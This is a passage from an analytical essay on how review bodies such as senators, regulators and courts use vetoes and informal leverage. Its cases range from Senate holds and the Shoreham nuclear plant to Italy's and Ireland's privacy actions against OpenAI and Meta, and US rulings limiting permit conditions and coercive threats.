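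Senators also gave up fairly little by not blocking supply, because many budget measures need separate laws, which senators can reject without stopping public servants' pay. For example, the government eventually dropped a planned charge for visits to the doctor because it could not get the measure through the Senate. The convention might be weaker if supply were the senators' only source of leverage.

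### Holds in the US Senate

The US Senate normally approves routine nominations by unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objects. A senator places a "hold" on a nominee by telling party leaders that he or she will object. The majority can still force a vote, but it must first vote to end debate and then allow up to two more hours of debate for most posts. The delay is small for one nominee, but 400 nominees could require up to 800 hours of debate, or 100 eight-hour days, not counting the votes.

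In February 2023 Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, began holding up the promotions of generals and admirals, which the Senate usually approves in large batches. He wanted the Pentagon to stop paying the travel costs of service members who went to another state for an abortion. He had linked the promotions to a policy that the officers had not made and that most had nothing to do with. When the head of the Marine Corps had a cardiac arrest in October, he had no confirmed deputy. By December more than 400 officers were waiting for their promotions.

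Several Republican colleagues sharply criticized Tuberville on the Senate floor, and a committee approved a temporary rule that would have let senators confirm the officers in groups. He lifted his holds on most of them on 5 December and on the rest two weeks later, before the full Senate voted on the rule. The Pentagon had not changed its policy, which lasted until President Trump returned to office in 2025.

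Democrats then used the same power much more widely, refusing unanimous consent in 2025 for nearly all of Trump's civilian nominees. In September the Republican majority used a simple majority vote to create a procedure for confirming nominees in groups. The Senate confirmed 48 in a single vote that month and 107 in another in October. The procedure does not cover judges or cabinet members, so senators can still delay those nominations.

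Among these conventions, this is the clearest case of a body's members losing power by overusing it. Majorities had tolerated holds for decades because each one did them little harm and they expected to need holds themselves when they were next in the minority. Once the holds covered nearly everyone, living with them was worse for the majority than changing the rules.

Individual senators had little reason to prevent this. A senator who places a hold gets the publicity and any concession, but all 100 senators lose out if the Senate abolishes holds. Cranborne, by contrast, led a party that could decide together how far to go. A review board may therefore find it harder to show restraint if each member can block a product alone than if it decides by majority.

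### Committee approvals after *Chadha*

A convention can also preserve a power after a court has declared it unlawful. From the 1930s, Congress passed many laws that gave officials some discretion but let one or both chambers, or sometimes a single committee, cancel their decisions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that this "legislative veto" was unconstitutional and that Congress could overrule officials only by passing a new law, which both chambers must approve and the president can veto.

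In *The Legislative Veto: Invalidated, It Survives* (1993), Louis Fisher of the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had put more than 200 new legislative vetoes into laws in the decade after the ruling. Most required an agency to get approval from particular committees before taking steps such as moving money between programmes. Presidents said when signing these laws that they would treat the requirements as having no legal force, but agencies generally kept asking for approval.

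Fisher's account of NASA shows why. One law capped spending on several NASA programmes but let the agency exceed the caps if the spending committees agreed. In 1984 President Reagan announced that officials could ignore such requirements for committee approval. The House committee responded that it would remove both the approval requirement and NASA's freedom to exceed the caps, so NASA would have needed a new Act each time it wanted to spend more. NASA's head then wrote to the committees promising not to exceed the caps without their consent. The promise was not legally binding, but both sides preferred it to needing a new Act each time.

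The committees had leverage because they would write NASA's budget the following year and could make it as rigid as they liked. Agencies also benefited, since asking permission left them more freedom than a detailed law would have. This may be why the practice lasted. A reviewer that can only impose restrictions gives the other side more reason to look for ways around it.

This leverage works less well on an administration that wants to spend less than Congress has approved. In August 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $4.9 billion in foreign aid by asking Congress to withdraw it so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to answer. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, said this was illegal. A threat to cut next year's foreign aid would have done little to change the administration's mind.

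### Constitutional hardball and the case against restraint

The legal scholar Mark Tushnet coined the term "constitutional hardball" in a 2004 paper of the same name. It describes the aggressive use of powers in ways that are clearly, or almost clearly, lawful but conflict with the unspoken understandings that people in a political system take for granted. His examples include redrawing election districts mid-decade to gain seats. He argued that politicians play hardball when they think the stakes are very high and that a defeat could be permanent.

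If so, conventions are weakest when people most need them. A party that expects to lose power for a generation gains little from its opponents' future restraint. Hardball also tends to spread, because the side that suffers from it sees less reason to hold back. In 2025 Democrats cited the nominees themselves to justify their blanket refusals, which Republicans then cited to justify the new procedure for nominees.

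Tushnet described hardball without treating it as always wrong. A convention may deserve to be broken, particularly if it mainly protects whoever is already in charge. The Salisbury convention helps the party in government, which also decides how much to put in its manifesto and how vaguely to word it. Restraint over regulations helps ministers, who write them. According to Blackwell, some MPs said that their party managers were happy for them to catch up on their correspondence in the committees that were supposed to examine regulations. If the Lords hold back as well, hardly anyone checks the regulations. Blackwell argued that the Lords should use their veto more often. The House of Lords Constitution Committee, in *Delegated Legislation and Parliament* (2016), likewise thought that Strathclyde's review had addressed the wrong issues by concentrating on the balance of power between the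 two Houses.

Restraint can also leave a danger unchecked. The government could drop its tax-credit cuts before anyone had lost money, but a company may not be able to undo the harm from an unsafe medical product. Suppose the software company's board never refuses a release because it is saving its veto for a great occasion. Managers may come to assume that the board will never refuse, and so sign contracts and hire staff before it meets. A refusal would then cost the company far more than it would have before those commitments, and would give it a stronger reason to abolish the board. Occasionally refusing a smaller product might keep managers from making that assumption, provided the board could show that the product was unsafe.

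## Case histories of regulators holding up whole programmes

The peers and senators in those disputes voted directly on what they wanted to stop. Regulators and local authorities often control much less, such as one document in a long application, but they can hold up a whole project by withholding a document it needs. In the 1980s, officials in New York and Massachusetts used this tactic against two finished nuclear power plants. One never operated commercially, and the other reached full power in 1990.

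### Suffolk County's refusal to plan

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, decides whether a reactor is safe. States may decide whether they need its electricity and what customers pay for it. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Congress told the NRC not to license a reactor without an adequate emergency plan for the surrounding area. The NRC's detailed standards required planning for a zone of about ten miles around the plant, and the NRC wrote them on the assumption that state and local governments would help write the plan and carry it out.

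The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) was building a reactor at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York. The county helped with emergency planning at first, but began to reconsider in 1982 and concluded that no plan could protect its residents. Long Island has few bridges to the mainland, and its roads are congested even on ordinary days. In 1983 the county resolved not to adopt or carry out any plan, and New York State supported it. The county then asked the NRC to end the licensing process, arguing that the necessary preparedness "does not and will not exist".

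The NRC refused, since Congress had allowed it to accept a utility's own plan. LILCO wrote one in which its employees would direct traffic, sound the sirens and tell the public what to do. The county and the state went to a New York court, which ruled in February 1985 that only governments could do some of these things. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Long Island Lighting Company* (1985), LILCO argued that federal law must override the state's, because otherwise New York would have a veto over the reactor. The NRC's appeal board disagreed, holding that traffic and public emergencies were matters for the state, even if a nuclear plant caused the emergency.

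The county now had something close to a veto. It would not carry out an evacuation plan, and LILCO legally could not.

The county had less success when it tried to stop others from rehearsing the plan. Federal officials scheduled an exercise for 13 February 1986 in which they would stand in for the absent local officials, and the county made such role-playing a crime. President Reagan had assured a local congressman that his administration did not favour overriding state and local objections to evacuation plans. In *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986), John Roberts, then a White House lawyer, thought the government could sue anyway, because the county opposed any plan rather than a particular one.

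Three days before the exercise, a federal court ruled that federal law overrode the county's law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986). But an appeals court confirmed that the county could still refuse to take part in the planning itself, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk* (1987).

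### New rules for Shoreham and Seabrook

In 1986 Massachusetts used the same tactic against Seabrook, a plant just over the state line in New Hampshire. Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit a plan for the six Massachusetts communities within ten miles of the reactor. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook Clears Another Hurdle to Start-up* reports that 140,000 people lived inside the ten-mile zone and that up to 70,000 crowded the nearby beaches in summer.

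The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its rules in late 1987, after receiving about 11,500 individual letters and 27,000 form letters on the proposal. Under the new rule, it would judge a utility's emergency plan by the same standards as a government's, but make allowance for governments not taking part. The NRC (1988) denied that it had ever meant to give local governments a veto. It described the rule as a general one, but acknowledged that the only pending applications it affected were those for the Shoreham and Seabrook plants.

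The new rule also let the NRC presume that, in a real accident, officials would try to protect the public and would generally follow the utility's plan. LILCO's employees could not direct traffic, but that mattered much less if the police would do it.

Opponents told a federal appeals court that it was unreasonable to presume this about governments that had refused to co-operate for years. The court upheld the rule in September 1988, reasoning that officials who disliked a plan would still use it in an emergency if they had no other (Turk, 1988). Suffolk County could credibly refuse to plan for an accident, but it could hardly threaten to abandon its residents during one. Its chief executive had accepted in 1985 that the county would respond to a real emergency.

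In November 1988 Reagan signed an order that let federal emergency managers write emergency plans for nuclear plants when states refused to. An aide to Mario Cuomo, New York's governor, feared that refusing to plan would no longer be enough to stop the Shoreham plant from opening. The state legislature had yet to approve a deal to close the plant, and the aide said, "Either they pass the bill or Shoreham opens", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Acts to Curb States’ Ability to Block A-Plants*.

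### Why only Seabrook opened

That deal fell through, but Cuomo and LILCO signed another in February 1989. Two months later the NRC voted 4–0 to let Shoreham run at full power. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* reports that Shoreham was the first US plant to get a licence based on a utility's emergency plan. LILCO had already agreed not to use the licence until its shareholders voted on scrapping the plant, and they approved the deal in June.

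New York had much more power over LILCO than the evacuation dispute suggests. State regulators set its electricity rates, and in 1985 they barred it from charging customers for $1.4 billion of Shoreham's cost, which they blamed on management errors. In 1986 the legislature created a public authority that could take over LILCO, by compulsory purchase if necessary, and close the plant.

Meanwhile, LILCO was paying for a reactor that earned nothing. The New York Court of Appeals' *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo* (1991) puts the cost of the plant at $5.5 billion and carrying costs, such as interest, at about $30 million a month, or $360 million for each year of delay.

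Under the 1989 agreement, LILCO transferred Shoreham to the new authority for $1 and agreed to pay for dismantling it. In return, the state promised to restore the company's finances and allowed rate increases that began at about 5 per cent a year.

According to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996), shareholders absorbed the $1.4 billion that regulators had disallowed, and customers became responsible for the other $4.2 billion. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for $424 of the average household's electricity bills, or nearly a third. LILCO had spent most of this money before the settlement, so customers might have paid much of it even if the plant had opened, but they would have got some electricity in return.

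The delay was expensive at Seabrook too. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the largest owner, filed for bankruptcy in January 1988 with $2.1 billion invested in a plant completed in mid-1986. The Roanoke Times links the bankruptcy to New Hampshire's refusal to let utilities charge customers for unfinished plants. But the company said it would keep seeking a licence, and eleven other utilities owned the remaining 64 per cent of the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Claims Bankruptcy as Seabrook Delays Mount*.

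The NRC licensed Seabrook in March 1990. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts called the NRC "a rogue agency" (Multinational Monitor, 1990). The plant reached full power in July, having cost $6.6 billion (Los Angeles Times, 1990). A federal court upheld the full-power licence the next year but found fault with the NRC's reasons for one decision on the earlier low-power licence (*Massachusetts v. NRC*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1991).

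Massachusetts could not buy the plant's lead owner or set its rates, and New Hampshire's governor, John Sununu, strongly supported the plant. In New York, the state that refused to plan could also offer the owner, LILCO, a rescue. This is probably the main reason the outcomes differed, but Long Island may well also be harder to evacuate, and LILCO had angered its customers by restoring power slowly after a hurricane in 1985. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 increased fears of nuclear power, though presumably around both plants.

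LILCO gave up Shoreham even though it got the licence, so the refusal to plan did not close the plant by itself. The refusal kept the reactor idle for years while the state assembled the takeover powers and the money that closed it.

### The suspension at Johns Hopkins

A regulator can stop a whole programme on its own if many projects depend on the same permission. To do federally funded research on human subjects, an American university must give the government an "assurance", a written promise to follow the rules that protect those subjects. In 2001 a single assurance covered Johns Hopkins University's medical school, its hospital and five related institutions.

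That May, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, inhaled the chemical hexamethonium in a Hopkins study of asthma. She died on 2 June. Federal inspectors visited in July and concluded that neither the researchers nor the review board had found published evidence that the chemical could damage the lungs, although a routine search would have found it.

The inspectors also examined the files of more than 60 other studies. They found that the university's boards did not discuss most new studies at their meetings, and that the medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. On 19 July the Office for Human Research Protections (2001), which oversees these assurances, suspended the one Hopkins relied on. PBS's *Research Halt* reports that this halted 2,400 studies with 15,000 participants and put $300 million of federal funding at stake. *Knapp appoints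 committee to investigate research ethics* (Gitlin, 2002) reports that the suspension did not apply to the School of Public Health or the university's main campus.

Edward Miller, the medical school's dean, called the suspension draconian. He told PBS that Hopkins had lost only one healthy volunteer in more than a century of trials. He also said Hopkins had answered the office's earlier concerns in December and heard nothing for seven months. Ernest Prentice, who advised the office on compliance, replied on the same programme that a complaint about one study can lead to an inspection of the whole system, and that failings in that system had led to the shutdown. On this view, Roche's death prompted the inspection, but the inspectors' findings justified the suspension.

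Hopkins produced a corrective plan in two days, and the office restored the assurance on 22 July, three days after suspending it. The office let studies resume if a full board had properly reviewed them in the past year, or if they qualified for a simpler review and had received it. The others had to wait for approval at a board meeting. Hopkins also had to submit monthly progress reports. By August 2002, when the Office for Human Research Protections (2002) lifted the last restrictions, the medical school had gone from two review boards to four and hired more staff.

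Hopkins agreed quickly more because of the office's leverage than because it was persuaded. In its letter restoring the assurance, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) acknowledged that Hopkins still disputed two of the main findings but had agreed to change its procedures anyway. Hopkins had no practical alternative, because a lawsuit would have taken far longer than three days and giving up federal money was not an option. It also had reason to expect the office to hold firm. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), the office and its predecessor had suspended or restricted assurances at nearly a dozen academic institutions, after a halt at Duke University in 1999 that shocked researchers.

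The office also limited the harm to patients by letting those already enrolled continue in a study if that was in their best interests. This made the suspension easier to defend, and would have made it easier to keep in place if Hopkins had resisted.

### Privacy regulators and AI products

European privacy regulators do not license chatbots, but under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a national authority can order a company to stop using personal data. A chatbot cannot run without handling data about its users. Italy's authority, the Garante, issued such an order to OpenAI on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The order formally concerned Italians' data, but OpenAI responded by withdrawing ChatGPT from the whole country.

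The Garante then made OpenAI's return conditional on a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and a check on users' ages. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making several changes. It could have stayed out of Italy, but other European authorities had begun to co-ordinate their own inquiries, and leaving the whole EU would have been a greater loss.

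The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports the regulator's finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

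The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not clear OpenAI of the violations, according to a law firm's analysis, ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in the EU normally deals with the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no such base when the Garante issued its emergency order, but it set one up in Ireland in early 2024, before the Garante decided on the fine. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) treats the ruling as evidence of a structural weakness in European enforcement.

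A company that can choose its regulator may be able to avoid a difficult one, though OpenAI could also have had ordinary business reasons for opening an Irish office. The office came too late to affect the first dispute. The Garante had won its changes to ChatGPT almost three years before the court ruled against the fine.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Meta in the EU, got a longer delay without issuing an order. Meta planned to start training its AI models in June 2024 on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. Privacy campaigners filed complaints in eleven countries, and the commission asked Meta to wait. Meta agreed on 14 June but called the delay a step backwards for European innovation.

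Meta also said that it could not yet launch its AI assistant in Europe because the product would be second-rate without local data. The commission's request concerned training and did not forbid the launch. In March 2025 Meta launched the assistant in Europe without having trained it on European users' posts. At least part of the delay therefore seems to have been Meta's own choice, and perhaps a way of putting pressure on the regulators in return.

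Meta began the training in late May 2025, about eleven months late. By then the European regulators had issued a joint opinion on AI models, and the Irish commission said Meta had improved its notices and made it easier for users to object. A few days before the training began, a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it.

A regulator does not have to prove its case to make a request, and a company that complies has no decision to appeal. But a request puts pressure on a company only if the company thinks an order might follow. In August 2024 the Irish commission showed it was willing to go further by taking the social network X to the High Court over its use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Meta's pause had not been legally binding, but X gave the court a binding promise to stop using the posts it had collected between early May and 1 August. The commission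 ended the case in September, when X made the promise permanent.

### The Skydance–Paramount merger

In July 2024 Paramount, the owner of the television network CBS, agreed to merge with the film company Skydance in a deal worth about $8 billion. CBS owned 28 local stations, and the FCC, the US broadcasting regulator, had to approve the transfer of their licences. The FCC does not license national news programmes, and the law forbids it to censor broadcasters. But Paramount could not complete the merger as planned without the stations.

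The review was still going on a year later. President Trump had also sued CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Paramount settled the case for $16 million in early July 2025. Later that month, Skydance promised the FCC that the merged company would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, offer a range of political viewpoints, and appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to examine complaints of bias. The FCC approved the merger on 24 July by two votes to one.

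Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, defended the commitments by saying that Americans no longer trusted the national news media to report fairly. He regarded ending the diversity programmes as a step against discrimination, and denied that Trump's lawsuit had anything to do with the review. Carr's supporters can point out that earlier commissions also read the FCC's public-interest test broadly. In 2011 the FCC approved Comcast's takeover of NBCUniversal with conditions that included more local news and cheap broadband for poor households.

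Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, dissented. She accused the FCC of using its power to press Paramount into settling a private lawsuit, and of imposing controls on newsroom decisions that violated the constitution's protection of free speech. The Comcast conditions do not fully answer her objection, because requiring more local news does not involve the government in judging whether a company's reporting is biased.

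It is hard to tell how much of this the FCC demanded. Skydance presented the commitments as its own and may have wanted some of them anyway. Carr had also publicly criticised CBS and diversity programmes, so Skydance could have guessed what he wanted without being asked. Either way, the companies had little reason to challenge the commitments in court after the merger went through, so no judge had to decide whether the FCC could have imposed them, or whether they were related closely enough to the transfer of station licences.

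The companies could have gone to court earlier to force a decision, but a lawsuit might have run past the merger agreement's deadline. The commitments probably cost very little compared with losing an $8 billion deal. In September 2025 Paramount appointed Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the conservative think tank the Hudson Institute, as its ombudsman.

### What the reviewers controlled

| Case | What the reviewer controlled | Way round it | Result |
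|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreham | Help with the evacuation plan | New federal rules, after four years | Licensed, but its owner had agreed to close it |
| Seabrook | Help with part of the evacuation plan | The same rules | Licensed and opened |
| Johns Hopkins | An assurance shared by 2,400 studies | None fast enough | Research began to resume after three days, under new procedures |
| Italy and ChatGPT | Use of Italians' data | Leaving Italy, and later an Irish base | Service returned in four weeks with changes |
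| Ireland and Meta | A possible order against training | Launching the assistant without European users' posts | Training began eleven months late with changes |
| Skydance–Paramount | Transfer of 28 station licences | A lawsuit, probably too slow | Approved with commitments on news and diversity programmes |

In the disputes that ended quickly, the organisation could give the reviewer what it wanted and keep its programme. Hopkins could add review boards, and OpenAI could rewrite a privacy notice. Suffolk County and Massachusetts maintained that no evacuation plan would be good enough, so the plants' owners had no concession to offer short of giving up the plants. That gave the owners and the NRC a strong reason to look for a way round the refusal, however long it took.

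## Court rulings on what a reviewer may demand

No judge decided whether Skydance's promises about news coverage were related closely enough to station licences. Courts have ruled on comparable demands in disputes over building permits, pressure on publishers and insurers, and the European Parliament's right to give an opinion.

### Conditions on building permits

James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a run-down bungalow on the California coast with a three-bedroom house. Their lot lay between two public beaches. The California Coastal Commission approved the house on condition that they let the public walk across their land between the sea wall and the high-tide line. The commission had put similar conditions on 43 of 60 permits along the same stretch of coast.

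The Commission argued that the house would help to hide the sea from the road, discourage people from using a beach they had a right to visit, and add to crowding. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the Commission could refuse a permit for these reasons. If so, the Commission could instead impose a condition that served the same purpose, such as a limit on the height of the house or even a requirement that the Nollans provide a public viewing spot. But a path along the sand would help only people already on the beach, and would do nothing for a driver who could not see the sea.

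The Court struck down the condition by five votes to four because it had no connection, or "nexus", to the reasons for reviewing the house. The majority compared it to a law that bans shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre but exempts anyone who pays the state treasury $100. The ban protects the public, but the exemption turns it into a way of raising money. The majority said California could buy a path across the Nollans' beach if it wanted one.

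A condition can have a nexus and still be excessive. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the owner of a plumbing supply shop in Oregon wanted to enlarge her building and pave the car park. The city asked for about a tenth of her land, partly to control flooding from a creek and partly for a cycle path. Both demands had some connection with her plans, since paving increases run-off and a bigger shop attracts more traffic. But the city had found only that the path could offset some of the extra traffic, and had not explained why flood control required public access to her land.

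The Court therefore added a second test, "rough proportionality", under which a condition must roughly match the harm the project would do. Suppose a new shop would cause 5 per cent of the traffic at a junction that needs $2 million of work. Charging the owner $100,000 would meet the test, but charging the full $2 million would not.

*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) closed two loopholes in these tests. Coy Koontz wanted to build on part of his land in Florida, much of it wetland, and offered to protect the rest. The water authority told him to build on much less or pay for work on public wetlands miles away. He refused, and it denied him the permit. The Utah Office of the Property Rights Ombudsman (2013) reports that he won in two Florida courts before the state's highest court ruled against him. The US Supreme Court held that the tests apply even when a reviewer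 denies a permit because the owner rejects its demand, and even when the demand is for money instead of land.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) extended the tests to conditions that legislators set. The California county charged George Sheetz $23,420 towards its roads before he could put up a small prefabricated house. Its elected board had set the fee in a schedule, and nobody had estimated how much traffic his house would cause. California's courts had applied the tests only to conditions that officials chose case by case, but all nine justices rejected that distinction. They left open whether a fee for a whole class of properties must match the harm as closely as one aimed at a single project. The Regulatory Review's *Legislative Exactions* (2024) traces the dispute to 1995, when the Court declined to hear a case about an Atlanta law that made car park owners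 plant trees.

The reasoning behind these cases resembles the bargaining ceiling. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, an owner will probably accept even an unreasonable demand if the permit is worth more to her than what she must give up. The justices disagreed about what would happen if courts limited such demands. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Nollan*, pointed out that the Commission could have refused the permit, so the Court had given the couple a windfall. Justice Kagan warned in *Koontz* that cautious officials might refuse permits rather than suggest changes that could lead to a lawsuit. The *Nollan* majority worried more that officials who could trade permits for favours would write needlessly strict rules so they could waive them, which would protect the coast less than milder rules that could not be traded away. Both effects are plausible, and the justices offered little evidence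 about which is larger.

### Why product approvals are different

The permit tests come from the US Constitution's ban on taking private property for public use without fair compensation. A regulator that tells a company to hire more testers or remove a feature takes no land and collects no money, so the tests might not apply.

Even a regulator that does demand property may have more freedom over products than over buildings. In *Nollan*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished an earlier case in which the chemical company Monsanto, to register a pesticide, had to let the government use and disclose trade secrets in its application. The Court had treated registration as a valuable government benefit that Monsanto received in exchange. In *Nollan*, it said that the right to build on one's own land is not a government benefit.

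The reach of the Monsanto exception is unclear. In 2015 the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit, remarking that raisins are a healthy snack and not a dangerous pesticide. By that reasoning, the exception might cover a powerful new drug but not a word processor. An AI system that can write both essays and computer viruses would be harder to classify.

The main legal limit on a product regulator is usually the law that grants its powers. US courts can overturn a refusal if the agency cannot explain its decision or relied on a reason the law does not allow. This limit is weaker when the law sets a standard as vague as the FCC's public-interest test.

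### Threats to suppress speech

The US constitution also forbids officials to use threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban. In Rhode Island, a state commission sent a book distributor lists of publications that it considered bad for young people. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but it told the distributor that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions and that local police had the lists. A police officer also visited to check what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped circulating the listed publications.

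In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that a Rhode Island commission had violated publishers' freedom of speech by sending a distributor notices that listed objectionable books. The distributor stopped selling the books, but not voluntarily, because it had reasonably taken the notices as threats. The commission had no formal power to ban books, but its actions were still unconstitutional because it relied on the threat of prosecution and on visits from the police.

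In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a regulator with much stronger powers. Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in February 2018. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance that Lloyd's of London underwrote. According to the NRA, Vullo told Lloyd's executives that she would be less interested in unrelated violations of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

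Lloyd's and two other insurance businesses admitted violations, agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance even where it was lawful, and paid fines totalling $13.3 million. The NRA sued. The case had not reached trial, so the justices assumed the NRA's account was true, and they unanimously held that it described a violation of free speech.

Officials may criticise a group harshly and urge companies to avoid it, but they may not say things that a reasonable person would understand as a threat of official action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts commonly consider the official's wording and tone, their power over the recipient, whether the recipient saw a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is decisive. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a strongly worded letter, which means more coming from a federal prosecutor than from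 a school board in another state.

This approach makes it harder for officials to disguise threats as warnings, as the negotiators Elster describes did. The Court also held that an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. It did not matter that some of the NRA's insurance was illegal, because Vullo could enforce the law but not use it to punish the group's views.

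The NRA won its First Amendment argument but recovered no damages from Vullo. In July 2025 an appeals court granted her qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier cases had made clear that their conduct was unlawful. Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator* reports that the judges found no such precedent for pressure over activities like underwriting, which are not themselves speech. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

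Bloomberg Government's *The Supreme Court’s Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now*, which criticises the immunity ruling, says courts have cited the 2024 decision in cases about other speakers with varied political views. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge relied on it in striking down an executive order against the law firm Perkins Coie. President Trump had told agencies to make government contractors disclose their dealings with the firm. This pressured the firm through its clients, much as Vullo had pressured the NRA through its insurers. The government appealed. By then, nine other large firms had promised a total of $940 million of free legal work to escape or avoid similar orders.

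The rule is still hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts find the line between persuasion and coercion unclear, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, says lower courts were still struggling with it after the NRA's case. Someone harmed indirectly must also show that the pressure caused the harm. In another 2024 case, social media users accused federal officials of coercing platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court rejected their case because the users had not adequately linked the officials' pressure to the removals they complained of or feared. The platforms might have made those removals under their own policies.

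The rule's bigger limitation, for most review bodies, is that it protects only speech. A regulator that threatens to hold up a medical device unless the company hires more testers is not trying to suppress speech, so the company would need a different legal argument.

### The right to be consulted

European courts have had to decide how long a body with only a right to be heard can make others wait. In March 1979 the Council of the European Communities asked the European Parliament for its opinion on production quotas for isoglucose, a sweetener made from cereals. The Council wanted the quotas in force by 1 July. In May, Parliament rejected a draft opinion and sent the proposal back to its agriculture committee.

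The Council of the European Communities adopted the quotas on 25 June anyway. Its *Council Regulation (EEC) No 1293/79* (1979) says that Parliament "has been consulted", but also that Parliament had not delivered an opinion.

Manufacturers challenged the law, and Parliament joined the case on their side. *The EU as an Area of Freedom, Security and…Diplomacy* (2026) describes the arguments. The Council argued that it had to ask for Parliament's opinion but could sometimes act without receiving it, because an advisory body should not be able to paralyse the process. Parliament replied that nobody had told it the matter was urgent, and that the Council could have requested an extraordinary session.

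In October 1980 the Court of Justice annulled the law because the Council had asked for the European Parliament's opinion but had not used every means of getting it in time. *Isoglucose case*, in the Penguin Companion to European Union, points out that Parliament had no formal power over the content of laws at the time, so the ruling gave it some influence that the treaties had not spelled out.

The manufacturers gained much less than Parliament, which could use the precedent in every later consultation. The European Commission (1980) reported that the Court had rejected all the manufacturers' basic complaints about the quotas. The Council then obtained Parliament's opinion and reimposed the quotas retroactively in 1981, and the Court upheld them the next year.

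The Court set a limit in 1995, in case C-65/93. Lower tariffs for developing countries were due to expire at the end of 1992, and the Council asked Parliament for an urgent opinion on extending them. Parliament agreed to treat the matter as urgent and put it on the agenda for 18 December. That day its members voted to end the sitting before they reached the item, for reasons unrelated to the tariffs. It was too late to arrange another session that year, so the Council adopted the extension on 21 December without Parliament's opinion.

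Parliament sued and lost. The judges held that the institutions owed each other sincere co-operation, and that Parliament could not complain about the lack of an opinion it had itself failed to provide. The case could have gone the other way. *The EU as an Area of Freedom, Security and…Diplomacy* notes that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, did not think the Council had shown that the matter was urgent.

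A consulted body can therefore take a reasonable time to examine a proposal, but it risks losing its protection if it lets an urgent deadline pass for an unrelated reason. Neither ruling settles whether it may openly hold back an opinion to win changes in the same proposal. Kardasheva's study covers the years after both rulings, so Parliament could evidently still gain something by waiting.

A law may stay in force for a time even after a successful lawsuit against it. Van Nuffel (1995), in *The Council's Obligation to Consult the European Parliament*, describes proper consultation as an essential requirement, without which a measure is void. But in July 1995 the Court annulled a directive on road charges because of faulty consultation and still kept its rules in effect until the Council replaced them, according to the case summary *Parliament v Council*.

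### Noah and Wu on agency threats

These rulings leave regulators plenty of room to make informal threats, and legal scholars disagree about whether they should. Lars Noah's *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997) criticises agencies that threaten a penalty, or withhold a benefit, to get "voluntary" concessions they could not impose directly. Noah objects that such agencies avoid the limits Congress set for them, public comment and review by the courts.

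One of Noah's concerns was that the FDA got drug companies to promise follow-up studies in return for approval, although it had no general power to require them. Congress gave it that power in 2007. A defender of the FDA could say that the agency saw the need before Congress did, though Noah's supporters could answer that it should have asked Congress for the power sooner.

Tim Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) defends the use of threats in industries that are changing quickly. A formal rule can take years, and an agency that writes one too early may lock in a mistake. If it does nothing, harmful practices may become too profitable to remove. An agency can use a public warning to tell companies what it is worried about, then easily drop the warning if the worry proves unfounded. A company that disagrees can defy the warning and force the agency to make its case formally. Wu thinks threats should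 be temporary, with proper rules or enforcement following once the industry settles down.

In 2014 Jerry Brito replied to Wu that companies often have no choice but to comply with an agency's threat, so the agency never has to test its evidence. Brito also thought that great uncertainty was a reason for regulators to wait. Nathan Cortez criticised Wu the same year too, but he argued that an agency that relies on threats for too long may end up with weak rules or none. His main example was the FDA, which for years relied on a draft policy from the 1980s for software in medical devices and never made it final.

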